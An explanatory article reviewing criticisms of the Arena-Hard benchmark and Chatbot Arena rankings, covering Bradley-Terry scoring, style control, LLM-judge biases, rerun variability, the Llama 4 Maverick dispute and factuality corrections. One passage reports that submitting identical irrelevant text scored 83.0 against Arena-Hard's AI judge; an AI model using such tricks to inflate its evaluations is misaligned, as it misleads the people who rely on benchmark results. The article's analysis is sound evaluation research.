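# Criticisms of Tianle Li's Arena-Hard benchmark and of Chatbot Arena scores

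## What did Tianle Li's team build, and how are the scores calculated?

Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard rank large language models, the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by comparing pairs of answers and recording which is better. Many older benchmarks count a model's correct answers, which works badly for many chatbot requests, such as drafting a letter or planning a piece of software, where many different answers can be acceptable. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website (from here on "the Arena"), pick the better answer themselves. Arena-Hard, originally a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts, leaves the choice to another language model, called an LLM judge. Critics object that the judge has biases, that the Arena's voters reward style over correctness, and that the Arena's rules favoured large companies.

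Tianle Li worked on both Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena as an undergraduate at the University of California, Berkeley. He belonged to LMSYS, the Large Model Systems Organization, a research group that launched the Arena in late April 2023. He is most closely associated with Arena-Hard, and he and Wei-Lin Chiang share first authorship of its paper, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024). Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Chiang also wrote *Does style matter?*, an August 2024 LMSYS post that introduced an adjustment for length and formatting. Li had a smaller part in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which describes the platform and its first 240,000 votes and lists him fifth of eleven authors.

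In his last year as a student, Li wrote on his homepage that his research focused on building the Arena and evaluating language models. He also interned at Nexusflow, an AI company, on the team that refines models after initial training.

The website has changed its name twice, which makes older criticism confusing to read. Chatbot Arena became LMArena, and its blog still used that name in January 2026 but had switched to Arena by March.

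### From a vote to an Arena score

A visitor types a prompt and receives two answers side by side, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons to choose A, choose B, declare a tie or reject both answers. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so reputation cannot easily sway it. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the platform, not the visitor, draws the two models, and that it changes the sampling weights as models arrive and retire.

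At its launch, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) turned votes into ratings with the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game. Elo ratings depend on the order of the games and give recent games heavy weight. That suits chess players, whose strength changes, better than fixed versions of language models. In December 2023 the group switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which uses all the votes together to find the set of strength scores, one per competitor, that best fits them. According to the update post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the ratings became much more stable and the confidence intervals more precise.

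On the Arena's scale the model has this form, where A and B stand for the two models' Arena scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400))

Suppose model A has 1,450 points and model B has 1,350. The difference is 100, so the exponent is −0.25, and 10 to the power −0.25 is about 0.56. The predicted chance that A wins is 1/1.56, or 64%. A lead of 10 points gives only 51.4%, an advantage few visitors would notice. Only the differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding 100 points to every model would not change them.

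A single score per model is a strong simplification. If model A usually beats model B and B usually beats model C, the formula has to predict that A beats C, even if C is better at the things A does badly. The score also can't show why people voted as they did, because a win counts the same whether they chose an answer for being correct or for looking pleasant.

### How Arena-Hard works

Collecting votes from thousands of visitors takes too long for a developer who wants to compare several versions of a model in one afternoon. Li's team built Arena-Hard as a substitute, and they put the cost of testing one model at about $20.

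The team began with 200,000 prompts from Arena visitors and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and anything not in English. Software then converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and grouped prompts with similar numbers into about 4,000 topic clusters. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it had: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. A cluster of greetings ("Yo, what up my brother") averaged 2.7 points, while a request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video had all seven.

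The team dropped prompts with fewer than 6 points and clusters that averaged below 5. (In the April 2024 launch post, now on Arena's site, the cut-off for clusters is stricter, an average of at least 6.) They then picked 250 of the remaining clusters at random and took two prompts from each, for a total of 500.

To check the scoring, Li and colleagues compared GPT-4-Turbo's labels on 200 prompts with the majority label from three other models, and found 85.6% agreement. No people rated the prompts in this check. The team also concedes that the seven qualities may tilt the selection towards technical subjects, and the finished set consists mostly of technical problems.

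The model being tested answers all 500 prompts. For each prompt, the judge, GPT-4-Turbo by default, compares the model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model, which in the first version was GPT-4-0314, an early release of GPT-4. The judge first writes its own solution and then gives one of five verdicts: A much better, A slightly better, about equal, B slightly better, or B much better. Because judges can favour whichever answer comes first, the judge repeats each comparison with the order reversed, so testing one model takes 1,000 judgments.

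Yorke (2026) explains in *Behind Aggregate Scores* that a strong preference counts as three wins, a slight one as one win and a tie as half a win. So if the judge strongly favours the new model in one order and slightly favours the baseline in the other, the new model leads three to one on that prompt. Because of this weighting, bad losses lower a model's score more than narrow ones, and an Arena-Hard score is not simply the share of prompts won.

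The team uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the weighted results into a strength for each model, then converts each strength into a win rate against the baseline, which always scores 50. They estimate the margin of error by bootstrapping, which means drawing 100 new samples from the judgments, with repeats allowed within each sample, and recalculating the scores for each one to see how much they vary.

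Version 2.0 kept the method but changed most of the components. It has 500 new hard prompts, of which Yorke counts 253 on coding and 247 on mathematics. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a separate set of 250 creative-writing prompts. The baseline for the hard prompts is o3-mini, a later and much stronger OpenAI model than GPT-4-0314. A score of 50 on version 2.0 therefore indicates a much stronger model than a 50 on the first version, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

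The judge also changed. The documentation that Yorke examined lists Gemini 2.5, a Google model, with style control as the official set-up, but the code uses GPT-4.1 by default. Two people can therefore report "the Arena-Hard v2.0 score" of the same model using different judges.

### Style control

Style control is the team's adjustment for length and formatting. It starts from the same Bradley-Terry model, written as a logistic regression, and adds a second term:

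P(left answer wins) = σ(Xᵢ·β + Zᵢ·γ)

Here i is the number of the comparison. Xᵢ is a list with one entry per model: 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. β is the list of model strengths, so Xᵢ·β is simply the left model's strength minus the right model's. Zᵢ lists the differences in style between the two answers, and γ holds one weight for each kind of difference. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. A computer searches for the β and γ that fit the recorded outcomes best, by minimising the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the formula gave to what actually happened. Without Zᵢ·γ, this is the ordinary Arena score. (Multiplying β by about 174 and adding a constant puts it on the 400-point scale.)

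The first version used four style features: answer length in tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, the entry in Zᵢ is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, put on a common scale. Dividing by the sum makes the measure proportional, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20/1,020, about 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, about 0.33.

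LMSYS found a weight of 0.249 for length in the Arena's votes, and weights between 0.019 and 0.031 for the three formatting features. If two equally strong models use the same formatting and one answer is longer by a full unit on the common scale, the formula gives the longer answer about a 56% chance of winning. For Arena-Hard, the team ran the same regression on the judge's verdicts and measured how densely headers, bold text and lists occur in an answer. Li contributed to a later post by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

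Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang pointed out a weakness in their own regression. It relies on votes that people happened to cast, and longer answers may be better, for instance because they show their reasoning. If so, the regression attributes some real quality to length and leaves it out of the model's score. They hoped to settle the matter with randomised trials.

### What the 98.6% refers to

Li and colleagues wanted evidence that a $20 test could substitute for the Arena, so they used several measures to compare Arena-Hard's results for twenty models with the Arena's April 2024 rankings.

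*Separability* is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. It measures how often the benchmark clearly ranks one model above another, but not whether that ranking is correct. Arena-Hard reached 87.4%, against 22.6% for MT-Bench, an older benchmark that also relies on an LLM judge.

*Confidence agreement* measures how well a benchmark's ordering of models matches the Arena's. Each pair of models scores 1 if both orderings are clear and match, −1 if both are clear but conflict, and 0 if either is unclear. The result is the average over all pairs.

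*Rank correlation*, in Spearman's version, compares each model's position in the two rankings and reaches 100% when the rankings are identical. It doesn't account for margins of error, so MT-Bench had a fairly high rank correlation of 89.9% even though it couldn't separate most of the models.

The team also calculated a Brier score, which penalises a benchmark for confident predictions that turn out wrong.

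The abstract advertises "98.6% correlation with human preference rankings", and Li and colleagues kept that wording when the paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. The results in the paper are more varied:

| Arena ranking used for comparison | Arena-Hard scores | Confidence agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All English prompts | Unadjusted | 90.9% | 93.2% |
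| English hard prompts | Unadjusted | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| English hard prompts, style-controlled | Unadjusted | 94.4% | 94.9% |
| English hard prompts, style-controlled | Style-controlled | 98.6% | 98.6% |

The 98.6% figure is a correlation only in the last row, where the team used only Arena votes on hard prompts and applied style control to both rankings. In the second row, 98.6% is a confidence agreement. The correlation with the general English ranking, which is closer to what most readers would understand by "human preference rankings", was 93.2%. With twenty models, that means a model's position typically differs by about two places between the two rankings, compared with about one place at 98.6%.

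The paper's definition of confidence agreement also contains a slip. It gives a score of 0 to every pair without a clear order, then averages over all pairs. Arena-Hard left about one pair in eight without a clear order, so the result could not exceed 87.4% under that definition. The launch post on Arena's site averages only over pairs that the Arena itself separates clearly, and the published figures are consistent with that method.

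Even so, selecting the prompts clearly helped. When the team replaced them with 500 random prompts from the Arena, the rank correlation fell from 94.7% to 64.7% in one sample and 72.5% in another, all under the same simplified procedure. But these figures come from tests of models such as Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They don't show how well version 2.0 performs, because it uses different prompts, a different baseline and different judges.

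These tests also measure agreement with the Arena, not correctness. If voters reward something other than a good answer, a judge that matches their preferences will still score well on every test.

It therefore matters which part of the system a critic is objecting to. Objections to the AI judge concern Arena-Hard, and so Li's own paper. Objections to the human votes concern the Arena's ranking, but they also affect Arena-Hard, because the team took its first prompts from the Arena and checked the benchmark against the Arena's ranking. The organisation that runs the site sets its rules, such as how often each model appears and how many private variants (unreleased versions under an alias) a company may test. LMArena named Chiang and Angelopoulos as its leads and Li as one of fifteen contributors, which is no evidence that he set its policies.

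## Does Arena-Hard's AI judge measure the quality of answers?

Arena-Hard has no answer key, so nobody can count how often its judge is wrong. Critics have looked for signs that something other than quality sways the verdicts, such as which model wrote an answer or how long it is. They have also asked whether the judge applies its stated criteria and whether it gives the same verdict when it judges the same answers again.

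### Self-preference

GPT-4-Turbo judged several models from its own developer, OpenAI. To see whether it favoured them, Li and colleagues compared each model's rank under this judge with its rank in the Arena's hard-prompts ranking. Three of five GPT models ranked one place higher under the judge, and two kept their place. Of four Claude models, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, one kept its place, two fell by one and one fell by two. On average, GPT models gained 0.6 of a place and Claude models lost one. (The paper gives the Claude figure as −0.8, apparently from dividing the total by five instead of four.) Self-preference would produce this pattern, but chance could also produce such small shifts among nine models.

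The choice of judge made a bigger difference. The team tried four judges and compared the resulting rankings with the Arena's general English ranking:

| Judge | Confidence agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 90.9% | 93.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.8% | 95.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.7% | 77.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 65.6% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, pooled | 91.5% | 96.5% |

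The last row shows the team's remedy for self-preference, which was to pool the verdicts of two judges. This made the average shifts smaller, with GPT models losing 0.4 of a place and Claude models gaining half a place. But the total error across the nine models rose from seven places under GPT-4-Turbo to eight under the pooled judges, with Claude 2.1 rising by three. The errors now ran in both directions, so they largely cancelled in the averages. Pooling also means paying for two judges, and the official set-up for version 2.0 went back to one.

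A judge may also favour models trained on its answers. Developers often train a model on text that a stronger model wrote. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects Arena-Hard scores. (The first author is Dawei Li of Arizona State University, not Tianle Li.) They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the copies against each other.

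GPT-4o and Gemini favoured the copies trained on their own answers, with a bias score of 28.7% for one small model and 37.1% for another. If two copies are evenly matched, a score of 28.7% means that each wins about 64% of comparisons under the judge that supplied its training answers and 36% under the other judge. There was almost no bias between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 (−1.5% and 1.0%). The bias also fell to 10.1% when the judges were models closely related to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and to 3.3% when they were more distantly related.

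The judges were not much better than chance at recognising the answers of "their" copies. Style seems to be part of the explanation, because rewriting the answers to remove it cut the bias between GPT and Gemini judges from 17.5% to 9.0%. Arena-Hard's style control would catch only some of this, because it counts length and formatting but not tone or sentence rhythm. The bias score only compares two judges, so it doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

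A judge that prefers its own answers may also be right to do so. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions whose answers they could check. On mathematics problems where exactly one of two answers was correct, the largest Qwen model they tested was right 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. A model that makes a mistake in solving a problem may well repeat it when judging answers, so an error in the solution that Arena-Hard's judge writes first could carry over into its verdict. However, Chen and colleagues found that judges were less likely to back their own wrong answers when they reasoned for longer before the verdict.

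Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of this apparent self-preference is confusion. They replaced the judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. If the judge votes for that answer just as often, it isn't favouring itself. With this comparison, about half of the earlier findings of self-preference lost statistical significance. On prompts from AlpacaEval, another benchmark with an LLM judge, the effect vanished for the smallest judge (from 49.8% to −0.2%) but only halved for one with 32 billion parameters (from 22.3% to 11.9%). A confused judge still gives wrong verdicts, but its mistakes don't systematically help one company.

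Newer results on other tasks conflict on whether AI judges favor their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models judge medical answers, and every one ranked its own answers higher than the rest of the panel did, by 1.22 places on average. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after adjusting for answer quality.

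One case on Arena-Hard itself is suggestive. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges rank ten recent models on the prompts from the benchmark's first version. The Gemini judge placed Gemini 2.5 Pro above Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, while all three Claude judges put Qwen first. But a length limit had cut off some answers, and Ayyagari could not rule that out as the cause of the disagreement.

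### Length and formatting

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues argued early on, in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), that Arena-Hard's judge rewards style over content. They asked judges to rate answers overall and on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Across the models they tested, mostly small ones built on Llama 3, the style score had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, averaged over four judges. The correlation was 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness.

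They then damaged the answers of their top-scoring model in different ways and had GPT-4o-mini judge the results. Making one important fact in each answer wrong lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers as far as possible lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in a sarcastic, irritating tone lowered it by 96%.

The small penalty for errors is worrying, but the comparison with sarcasm is a little unfair. The tone was extreme, and many people would also reject such answers. A small model also makes many mistakes on hard prompts, so one more may not change which answer is better.

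The team's answer to this kind of bias is style control, and Tianle Li and colleagues tested it by trying to inflate scores on purpose. They gave Llama-3.1-70B one of four extra instructions: explain in as much detail as possible, use as much markdown as possible (the code for headers, bold text and lists), never use markdown, or be chatty. GPT-4-Turbo judged the results:

| Instruction | Average length in tokens | Score | Score with style control |
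|---|---|---|---|
| None | 606 | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| More detail | 834 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| More markdown | 601 | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| No markdown | 522 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| Chatty | 623 | 44.3 | 39.5 |

Without style control, adding one sentence that asked for detail raised the score by nine points. With style control, the detailed version scored slightly below the plain one. If the instructions changed only the style, a perfect correction would give all five versions the same score. Style control comes close for four of them, whose scores are within 2.2 points of each other. Those differences mean little because Arena-Hard's margins of error for models at this level are two to three points either way.

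The markdown-heavy version is the exception. Its score was almost unchanged (44.9 against 44.5), yet style control lowered it by ten points, so the correction looks too harsh. One likely reason is that style control uses a single weight for each kind of formatting, estimated over many models, which implies that more formatting always brings more advantage. In this test, removing the markdown lowered the score by seven points but adding more gained almost nothing, so the formula subtracted a bonus the answers had never received. Alternatively, the instruction may have made the answers worse and the formatting hid this from the judge. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

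Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern. After style control, their markdown-heavy versions scored 6.2 and 5.3 points below the plain ones, and both detailed versions scored 4.3 points below. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can game the corrected scores through length or markdown. Their data support only the narrower claim that none of these four instructions raised the corrected score of any of the three models.

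As the team pointed out, style control can't separate useful detail from padding. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested the effect of padding in a controlled experiment, lengthening answers to about 2.8 times their original length without improving them, so a fair judge should call a tie. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) preferred the padded answers. GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers (−0.12).

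When Soumik cut answers off partway, all five judges chose the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases. So these judges can distinguish complete answers from incomplete ones, though some also favour longer answers even when the extra length adds nothing. The truncation test was easy, however, because a truncated answer is visibly broken, and it is much harder to detect that a fluent answer lacks an important warning.

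Formatting had a larger effect than length for four of the five judges. When the same content was presented in markdown and in plain prose, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the strongest bias towards markdown, at +0.76. Two people who looked at 30 of these pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it in 73% to 97% of cases. Since the official judge for Arena-Hard v2.0 is a Gemini 2.5 model, scores from that version without style control deserve particular caution. Pooling judges from different companies would not solve this problem, because those from Google, Anthropic and Meta all favored markdown.

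### Do the stated criteria explain the verdicts?

Even a judge without these biases might not measure the quality of answers. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that submitting the same irrelevant text for every prompt scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard. The paper tested the first version, so its result doesn't establish whether version 2.0, which uses newer judges, has the same weakness.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, examined ordinary answers. Their judges again rated each pair of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. If the judge follows its criteria, the five ratings should largely determine the verdict. To check, the researchers fitted a formula of this kind:

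overall = β₀ + β₁·correctness + β₂·completeness + β₃·safety + β₄·conciseness + β₅·style + error

The weights β are whatever values fit the judge's verdicts best, so the judge is free to care more about some criteria than others. The researchers also tried a more flexible formula with squares and products of the ratings, in case the judge combined them in a more complicated way. The share of variation that even the better formula left unexplained was:

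| Judge | Unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The second test checked whether the criteria measure different things. The correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria, so a model that ranked high on one almost always ranked high on the others.

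These figures are for the 500 prompts in Arena-Hard's first version. None of the four judges was Arena-Hard's default, and the researchers added the five separate ratings. The standard instructions mention helpfulness, relevance, conciseness, creativity, errors and missing information, but require only an overall verdict. The 90% figure quoted in the abstract comes from a fairly small model with its reasoning switched off. The figure for GPT-4o-mini, the judge in the table closest to a normal Arena-Hard judge, is 26.2%.

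Unexplained variation may reflect something real that the five criteria leave out, such as whether an answer addresses what the user needs, rather than noise. High correlations between criteria are also partly expected, since better models tend to write answers that are both more correct and more complete. Still, a correlation of 0.93 is high enough to cast doubt on any claim that the judge weighs five separate qualities. It also weakens the argument in *Style Outweighs Substance*. If a judge gives much the same rating on every criterion, a near-perfect correlation between style and the overall score may reflect one general impression rather than a particular preference for style.

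Feuer and colleagues also criticize the Bradley-Terry step, which turns the verdicts into one score per model. After this step, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation, which the researchers take as a sign that the method hides uncertainty. A more ordinary explanation is that averaging hundreds of verdicts removes much of the random variation in each of them, as it should. But averaging can't remove an error that affects all the verdicts in the same direction, such as a bias toward markdown.

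### Repeatability

Running the judge more than once on the same answers directly measures how much its judgments vary at random. Yorke did this for version 2.0 with GPT-4.1 as the judge. She kept the prompts and answers fixed, used the same dated release of the judge, and set its temperature to zero, which makes a model choose the most likely next word. Even with these settings, services that run models for many customers at once do not always return identical output.

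GPT-4.1 mini, the model under test, scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 against o3-mini in three runs. Between pairs of runs, the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on an average of 21.2% of prompts. Most changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini, so the overall score changed little.

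A shift of one point can still change a model's rank on a full leaderboard. Among 28 models, the three runs placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th, because several competitors had nearly the same score. Arena-Hard's published margins of error are wide enough to cover such a shift, so the mistake is to read the ranks without them.

Changing the judge or its instructions altered more verdicts, sometimes with almost no effect on the total score. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the total moved by only 0.18 points, but 38.3% of verdicts changed. Telling GPT-4.1 to put accuracy first moved the total by half a point and changed 26.9% of verdicts.

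Yorke's study covers only one pair of models, which she chose because they were almost equally strong, and verdicts change most on near-ties. On prompts where the judge had no preference in a separate run, 43.4% of outcomes changed, compared with about 5% where it had a strong preference. All the main runs took place on one day. Yorke also had almost no correct answers to check the verdicts against, so her results show how often verdicts change but not how often they are wrong.

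Ayyagari found much lower rates with the first version's prompts. Over ten reruns, the chance that two runs disagreed on a verdict was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.57% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the gap exists because the two studies count different things. Ayyagari looked at single verdicts with the answers always in the same order, while Yorke combined two verdicts per prompt, so a change in either could change the outcome. The baseline for Ayyagari's ten models, GPT-4-0314, was also much older, which probably left fewer close comparisons. Yorke suspects that the format of the verdict matters most. When she asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without reasoning, only 2% to 7% of outcomes changed on a rerun.

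With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the same models made up the top three and the top five in all ten of Ayyagari's reruns. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the top three differed in more than half of the pairs of runs. Under Gemini, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to order reliably. A perfectly consistent judge would have left just as many unresolved, because 500 prompts are too few to separate nearly equal models, so rerunning the judge would do little to settle their order. The judge's inconsistency matters more to developers who use individual verdicts as training data, because the changes don't cancel out as they do in a total score.

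## Do human votes reward style over correctness?

Li's team tested Arena-Hard by how closely it matched the Arena's votes, so a fault in the votes could carry over to the benchmark. Visitors to the Arena write their own questions, need no expertise and can vote without checking either answer. They can usually tell which answer is better for them when the request is easy, such as rewording an email. But they may ask a hard question because they don't know the answer, so a fluent wrong reply can win their vote over a correct but plain one. The JudgeBench paper, from the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, also argues that human judgments become less reliable as tasks get harder. Arena-Hard contains only hard prompts, where this problem should be worst.

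### What style control changed on the Arena

In August 2024, Li and colleagues set out to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked so high on the Arena and why Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. Adjusting for length and formatting moved several models a long way:

| Model | Overall rank, before and after | Hard-prompts rank, before and after |
|---|---|---|
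| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 → 5 | 2 → 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

The post's summary lists Llama-3.1-405B among the models that rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change.

A one-unit difference in length corresponds to about 43 points on the Arena's scale, compared with about 5 points for lists, the strongest formatting feature. If the regression leaves length out, formatting looks more important and the weight for lists more than triples, because long answers also tend to contain more formatting.

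Models varied widely around these averages. Adjusting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, while adjusting for formatting alone moved it to 8th. It had apparently lost more votes because of its sparse formatting than because of its shorter answers.

Style control appears to have become the default for the text ranking by August 2025. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company made an exception on August 26 for the search ranking, where style affected votes differently. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also uses style control.

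### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, and a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" took second place on the Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model that people could download was a different version. Meta's fine print, quoted in The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, described the ranked model as an experimental chat version "optimized for conversationality".

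The ranked model was labelled "experimental", but many users assumed that the ranking applied to the public release. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that they soon noticed the released model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers of the ranked one. In an example from Surge AI, the ranked version was asked what time it was and responded with bullet points, bold text and emojis, but didn't answer the question.

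LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could read the answers. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena promised to rank the public version and to update its policies to support "fair, reproducible evaluations". Wiggers reports in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that the public version finished below the older GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and that the site's maintainers apologised.

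The gap between the two versions is strong evidence that tuning a model to voters' tastes can greatly raise its rank. It is weaker evidence that voters reward errors, because Meta may have changed more than the style of the answers, and the rankings don't show which version made more mistakes.

### Tone, flattery and confidence

The original style control could not adjust for cheerfulness. In the same month as the Maverick dispute, Chen and colleagues added emoji count and tone to the regression, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the tone of the models' replies on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and the experimental Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

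Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, by 54% to 46%, perhaps because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them ("Roast me"). These win rates don't adjust for the models' strength, so part of the gap may arise because better models are also friendlier. A positive tone was still associated with winning in the regression, which does adjust for strength, but the weights for tone were much smaller than the one for length (0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral, against 0.238).

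The weight for emojis was −0.004, so they had practically no effect on votes once the analysis controlled for tone. Surge AI, however, lists emojis among the easiest ways to climb the ranking. If Maverick's emojis helped it, they probably did so by making the answers sound cheerful.

Flattery and false confidence are harder to remove. The instructions told Gemini to ignore the user's messages, so its labels could not reflect whether praise was deserved. A reply that calmly agreed with a user's mistake would count as neutral, as would a false statement in a confident, factual voice. A broader correction would also have the problem that Li and colleagues had already found with length. An encouraging tone may be part of a good answer to a nervous student, but the regression would still treat it as style.

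Arena has since found other influences on the votes. In 2026 it began turning some ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to the regression for each effect.

### Do voters notice errors?

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tested this by having crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers that contained deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. When Wu and Aji asked for separate ratings of accuracy and other qualities, the language models' judgments improved, but the crowd workers' did not change significantly. However, the crowd workers were judging answers to questions that someone else had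 chosen, whereas the Arena's visitors ask about things they want to know.

The Arena's own early check was more favourable. Chiang and colleagues (2024) had experts fact-check both answers in a sample of battles and then choose a winner. The original voters agreed with the experts in 72% to 83% of cases, while the experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to voters overlooking factual errors. But every battle in the sample was between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model, and differences between two of today's best models are probably harder to spot.

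Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has almost twice the area. In another, voters preferred an answer that misplaced a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge sells human labelling to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the claim that unpaid volunteers do this work badly.

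If Surge's reviewers simply chose between two answers, random votes would disagree with them about half the time, which is close to the 52% Surge found. But the votes can't be random, because then every model would have roughly the same score. Either voters consistently want something that Surge's reviewers don't, or the sample contained many close calls. How much the figure means depends on how Surge chose the votes and whether its reviewers knew which answer had won.

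Surge's other claim, that the Arena has no quality control, is wrong. Since September 2025, the company that runs the Arena has removed votes from people whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal. This filter can catch someone who clicks at random, but not someone who reads both answers and believes the wrong one.

The largest body of evidence comes from Arena itself, which introduced a factuality ranking in July 2026 based on more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles. Software split each answer into claims and kept those that were objective and checkable on the web. AI search agents then estimated how likely each claim was to be true. About 87% of the claims in ordinary text battles were true.

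For each battle, Arena averages these probabilities for each side and turns the difference into a result between 0 and 1:

factuality result for A = σ((p_A − p_B) / T)

Here p_A and p_B are the two averages, σ is the same function as in style control, and T is a constant that makes these results vary about as much as human votes do. Equal averages give 0.5, a tie. An answer with no checkable claims ties with a truthful opponent and beats one whose claims are mostly false. Arena then looks for the single set of model scores that best fits both kinds of result, by minimising

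(1 − w) · (error on votes) + w · (error on factuality)

plus a small penalty on extreme scores. The weight w is 25% by default.

Across models, the vote-based score and the factuality score had only a weak positive correlation, and most of the models that voters liked best lost points as w increased. Claude and Gemini models tended to fall or stay level, while GPT and Grok models tended to rise or stay level. Almost every company's vote-based scores had risen over time, but only OpenAI had also steadily improved its factuality. A rising Arena score is therefore poor evidence that a company's models have become more accurate.

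This doesn't prove that style is the cause. Voters may choose an answer because it is more complete or fits the question better, and a model can keep its factuality high by making very few claims. Most claims are true, so many battles may contain no error for voters to notice, which would weaken the correlation even if voters were careful. The averages also treat a wrong date the same as a dangerous medical mistake. Arena concedes in *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* that its checking is "very pedantic".

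Arena launched its factuality correction as an optional setting, so the default text ranking showed scores without it. The votes that Li and colleagues used to check Arena-Hard in 2024 also lacked this correction.

### Preference, expert questions and agents

Arena's main defence is that preference is worth measuring in its own right. It argues in its factuality post that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do" because a chatbot has to communicate well. This is plainly right for many requests. Someone who wants a wedding speech, for example, can judge the result better than any fact-checker. The defence is weaker when a company advertises its Arena rank as proof of general ability.

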